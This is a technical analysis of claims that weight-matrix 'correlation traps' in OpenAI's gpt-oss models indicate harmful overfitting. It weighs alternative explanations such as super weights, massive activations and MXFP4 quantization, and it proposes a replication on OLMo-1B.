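Prakash and Martin also applied the shuffle test to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two large language models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. They found many traps in both and suggest that the models may have overfitted in harmful ways. The traps could instead come from a few very large weights of the kind that some language models need to write coherent text.

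### Many traps but no behavioural test

In February 2026, Prakash and Martin plotted WeightWatcher alpha for the layers of both models. They said that an unusually large number of layers had an alpha below 2, and they mentioned traps without showing them. In May they plotted the number of traps per layer but did not include a table of the counts. They inferred from these plots that large language models "may be inadvertently overfitting their training data".

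Prakash and Martin are more cautious in their limitations section, where they call the gpt-oss results "screening evidence only" and accept that the counts don't establish harmful behaviour. This reading is better supported, because they didn't remove any traps from these models or compare the models' performance on training data and new data. They also warn against using trap counts as universal safety scores without further tests, but in the next paragraph they suggest that regulators could use traps as an unbiased gauge of model safety.

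This experiment also lacks the comparison over time that the three smaller ones include. Only the final weights are available, so the traps could have appeared early in training and done no damage since.

The low alphas add little evidence, because traps can distort alpha and half of the matrices in the modular-addition network had an alpha below 2 when the network was at its peak.

The gpt-oss models can solve some new problems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without tools, the larger model scored 92.5 per cent and the smaller one 91.7 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. The card gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2024, so they could not have memorized the answers unless the problems entered a later stage of training. They may still have overfitted in other areas.

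### How large would an extreme weight have to be?

Both models are mixture-of-experts transformers. Each layer has an attention block and a set of small networks called experts, and a router chooses four experts for each token. OpenAI lists a model width of 2,880 and 64 query heads of size 64, so the query matrix is 4,096 by 2,880. The key and value matrices are smaller because there are only eight key-value heads.

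The larger model's 4,608 experts have 114.71 billion parameters in total, or about 24.9 million each, which is consistent with three 2,880 by 2,880 matrices per expert. The table gives the detachment threshold for each shape, along with the corresponding threshold for a nonzero average.

| Matrix | Shape | Single weight needed | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries and output | 4,096 by 2,880 | 59σ | 0.017σ |
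| Attention keys and values | 2,880 by 512 | 35σ | 0.029σ |
| Each of an expert's three matrices | 2,880 by 2,880 | 54σ | 0.019σ |
| Router, gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 by 128 | 25σ | 0.041σ |
| Router, gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 by 32 | 17σ | 0.057σ |
| Token embedding | 201,088 by 2,880 | 155σ | 0.006σ |

Ordinary weights in the large matrices are far below the single-weight thresholds. If the 11.8 million weights in a query matrix followed a Laplace distribution, the largest would typically be about 11.5σ. A spike far beyond the bulk edge would therefore require an exceptionally large weight or a small shift in the average. Prakash and Martin don't publish the largest weights or the averages, so the cause of the gpt-oss traps is unknown.

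Some of the traps could also be noise, since about one pure-noise matrix in twenty passes a cutoff of one Tracy-Widom unit. A layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 388 matrices, counting three in each of its 128 experts and four in its attention block. If the test covered all of them, chance alone would produce about 19 traps per layer. The same test would produce about 5 per layer in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer. If the test covered only attention, chance would produce about one trap in every five layers. Prakash and Martin don't say whether they included the experts, or whether "layer" means a whole transformer layer or a single matrix. Without that information and the sizes of the spikes, it is hard to tell whether a count is high.

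### How one weight can create a very large activation

Before the current generation of language models, researchers already knew that a few parameters could matter far more than the rest. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that setting 24 parameters to zero in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, increased its loss almost fourfold. They were the scale and bias of one coordinate in the LayerNorm steps of 12 layers. These parameters belong to vectors rather than weight matrices, so the shuffle test could not detect them, however large they were.

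Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one particular weight of the roughly seven billion in Llama-7B made the model produce gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight. Each model they examined had at most six super weights, and all of them were in a down projection, the last matrix of a layer's feed-forward block.

The down projection turns several thousand hidden values into the block's output. Output j is the sum

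yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖxₖ

Suppose there are 10,000 hidden values of about 1 and the weights are about 0.02, all with random signs. Most terms cancel, so each output is typically about 2. Now suppose one hidden value is 300. In the one row where its weight is 1, it adds 300 to the output. In the other rows its weight is about 0.02 and it adds only about 6, so one output is far larger than all the others.

A transformer layer adds its output to a running vector that every later layer takes as input, so this large value can persist through the rest of the model. Earlier researchers had called these values massive activations. Yu and colleagues attributed the one in Llama-7B to the super weight because deleting that weight reduced the activation by 75 per cent. They then compared the deletion with two other changes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

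| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation accounts for about 42 per cent of the super weight's effect on accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because in the last row the scores on two of the seven tests match the original model's to two decimal places, while the other five are still far below it. If the two matching scores are copying errors, the recovery is about 31 per cent on the remaining tests.

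The super weight also makes common function words less likely. Asked to continue "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 per cent. Making super weights somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy, whereas one would expect it to lower accuracy if their size were a symptom of harmful overfitting.

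If a super weight is large enough to leave a spike, its trap would be "harmful" in Prakash and Martin's sense. Finding "harmful" traps in gpt-oss would therefore not be enough to show overfitting.

### An important weight need not leave a trap

Some of the 7,000 weights that hardly mattered in Llama-7B were larger than the super weight. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found more evidence that a weight's size does not determine its importance. They first deleted known super weights from five models, and all five became far worse at predicting text. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000.

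They then deleted the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Accuracy and perplexity barely changed. This test can't establish Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that the super-weight effect is not universal, because they chose the weights by size instead of looking for activation spikes, and a super weight need not be among the largest. The result does show that a model may not need its largest weights.

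A down projection in OLMo-1B is 8,192 by 2,048, so a single weight must exceed the detachment threshold of 64σ to leave a spike. Subramanian and colleagues report that the model's super weights have an average size of 0.206 and are about 58 times as large as their neighbours. If those neighbours are typical of a Laplace distribution, σ is about 0.005 and the average super weight is roughly 41σ, which is too small to leave a trap.

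The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83. With the same σ, that is 166σ, large enough to produce an eigenvalue about twice the bulk edge. But σ is uncertain, because an average of ratios can be misleading when some neighbours are close to zero. If the true σ is above 0.013, even a weight of 0.83 would produce no spike.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has larger top weights, at about 1.20, and deleting them had no measurable effect. Its down projections are 8,960 by 1,536, so the threshold is 61σ. If σ is below about 0.02 in the relevant layer, these weights produce a benign trap. The shuffle test could therefore detect weights that a model doesn't need while missing a weight that another model can't work without.

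A model can be sensitive to the exact values of its large weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on four-choice science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 60.7 to 25.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, though they tried only one random seed. If the rest of a network has adapted to a trap, removing the trap could lower accuracy for a similar reason.

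### Does gpt-oss need super weights?

The evidence for super weights comes mainly from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a weight inside one expert affects only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched for super weights in several open mixture-of-experts models. All of them had activation spikes, but deleting the candidate weights made only Qwen3-MoE's output incoherent.

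*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had already identified the three experts that contained Qwen3-MoE's super weights as important. It showed that removing a very small number of experts can greatly reduce a model's output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning. Wesel found that deleting single weights within those experts was enough to cause such a drop. Wesel suggests that the models differ because Qwen3-MoE balances the work of its experts over larger batches, which lets them specialize more, but did not test this by training new models.

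Two features of gpt-oss might reduce its need for super weights. The first is a learned bias in each attention head that, according to OpenAI, lets the head attend to nothing. Attention weights normally have to add up to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, its attention must still go somewhere, often to the first token. Deleting the super weights in Qwen3-MoE reduced attention to that token, which suggests that they help to create this pattern. With the learned bias, gpt-oss may not need a massive activation for this purpose.

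The other feature is a limit on the hidden values. *llmcompressor.modeling.gpt_oss*, from the documentation of the model-compression tool LLM Compressor, gives the calculation inside an expert. The expert clamps two intermediate values to a limit L before using them to compute the input to the down projection, so this input can't exceed L(L + 1) in size. With L = 7, the maximum is 56, so a weight of 1 could add at most 56 to an output. The hidden value of 300 in the earlier example would have added 300.

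Massive activations also don't have to come from a single weight. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) links tokens with unusually large activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the relevant part of the network. Such a direction can be spread over many weights of ordinary size, and it would then not produce a correlation trap.

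Super weights are therefore only a plausible cause of some gpt-oss traps. Super weights would explain the traps better if they were concentrated in the down projections of a few experts in early layers than if they appeared throughout the attention matrices.

### Could the 4-bit storage format create or hide traps?

OpenAI stores the expert weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. The experts hold about 98 per cent of the parameters in gpt-oss-120b and 91 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. The attention matrices don't use MXFP4, so the format can't explain any traps in them.

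MXFP4 divides the weights into blocks of 32. Each weight gets a 4-bit code for a sign and one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The weights in a block share an 8-bit scale, a power of two, and multiplying a coded value by the scale gives the weight. The scale adds 8/32, or 0.25, bits per weight, for a total of 4.25.

The format can store an extreme weight, but it then stores the other weights in the same block less precisely. Suppose an expert matrix has a σ of 0.02 and one weight of 1.08, or 54σ, which is just above the threshold. The standard conversion rule chooses a scale of 0.25 for that weight's block. Divided by the scale, the weight is 4.32, which rounds to 4 and is stored as 1.00. The smallest nonzero magnitude the block can store is now 0.125, so any weight with a magnitude below 0.0625 becomes zero, including nearly all of the other 31 weights.

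The extreme weight has also dropped from 54σ to 50σ and no longer exceeds the threshold. Under this rule, rounding can reduce the largest weight in a block by up to 25 per cent or increase it by up to 20 per cent. Rounding can therefore remove or create a spike near the edge, but it can't turn the largest ordinary weight, at about 11σ, into one of 54σ.

OpenAI kept the expert weights in MXFP4 during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and use tools, so the models adapted to the rounded values. Because an extreme weight makes its neighbours round to zero, this stage might also have discouraged extreme weights, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

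A mistake in converting the weights back to ordinary numbers could have a much larger effect. If a program ignored the scales, the largest weight in almost every block would become 4 or 6, so extreme weights would no longer stand out and the traps they cause would disappear. If a program instead read each stored byte, which packs two codes, as a number from 0 to 255, the average would be far above zero, and every expert matrix would have a trap whatever the model had learned.

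Neither paper by Prakash and Martin explains how they converted the weights. They may well have used software that does it correctly, but anyone trying to reproduce the counts needs to know the method.

One could also look for extreme weights in the experts quickly by reading only the shared scales, which make up about 6 per cent of the stored expert data. If the weights are Laplace-distributed, the largest of the 32 in a block is typically about 3σ, so a weight of 54σ would make the block's scale about 16 times as large as usual. If an expert matrix had traps far beyond the edge but no unusually large scales, the likely cause would be a shifted average or a conversion error.

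### No comparison models and no replication

There appear to be no published trap counts for other open language models, and no independent group seems to have repeated the gpt-oss measurements. Before gpt-oss, the main example of a trap in a released model was a single layer of VGG16. Martin and Hinrichs give a usual range of alpha for large, well-trained networks, but there is no baseline for traps, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss has more traps than other models of its size.

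OLMo-1B would be a good model for a first comparison because its training data are public and the positions of two super weights are known. Researchers could count its traps at several points in training, list the weights above the detachment threshold, and replace those weights one at a time with ordinary values. After each replacement, they could measure perplexity on text from the training set and on similar text the model had never seen.

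If replacing a weight made predictions much worse on both the training text and new text, the model would depend on that weight for language in general. If it made predictions worse on the training text but not on new text, the weight would probably be storing something specific to the training text. Only the second result would support the claim that traps in large language models are a sign of harmful overfitting.
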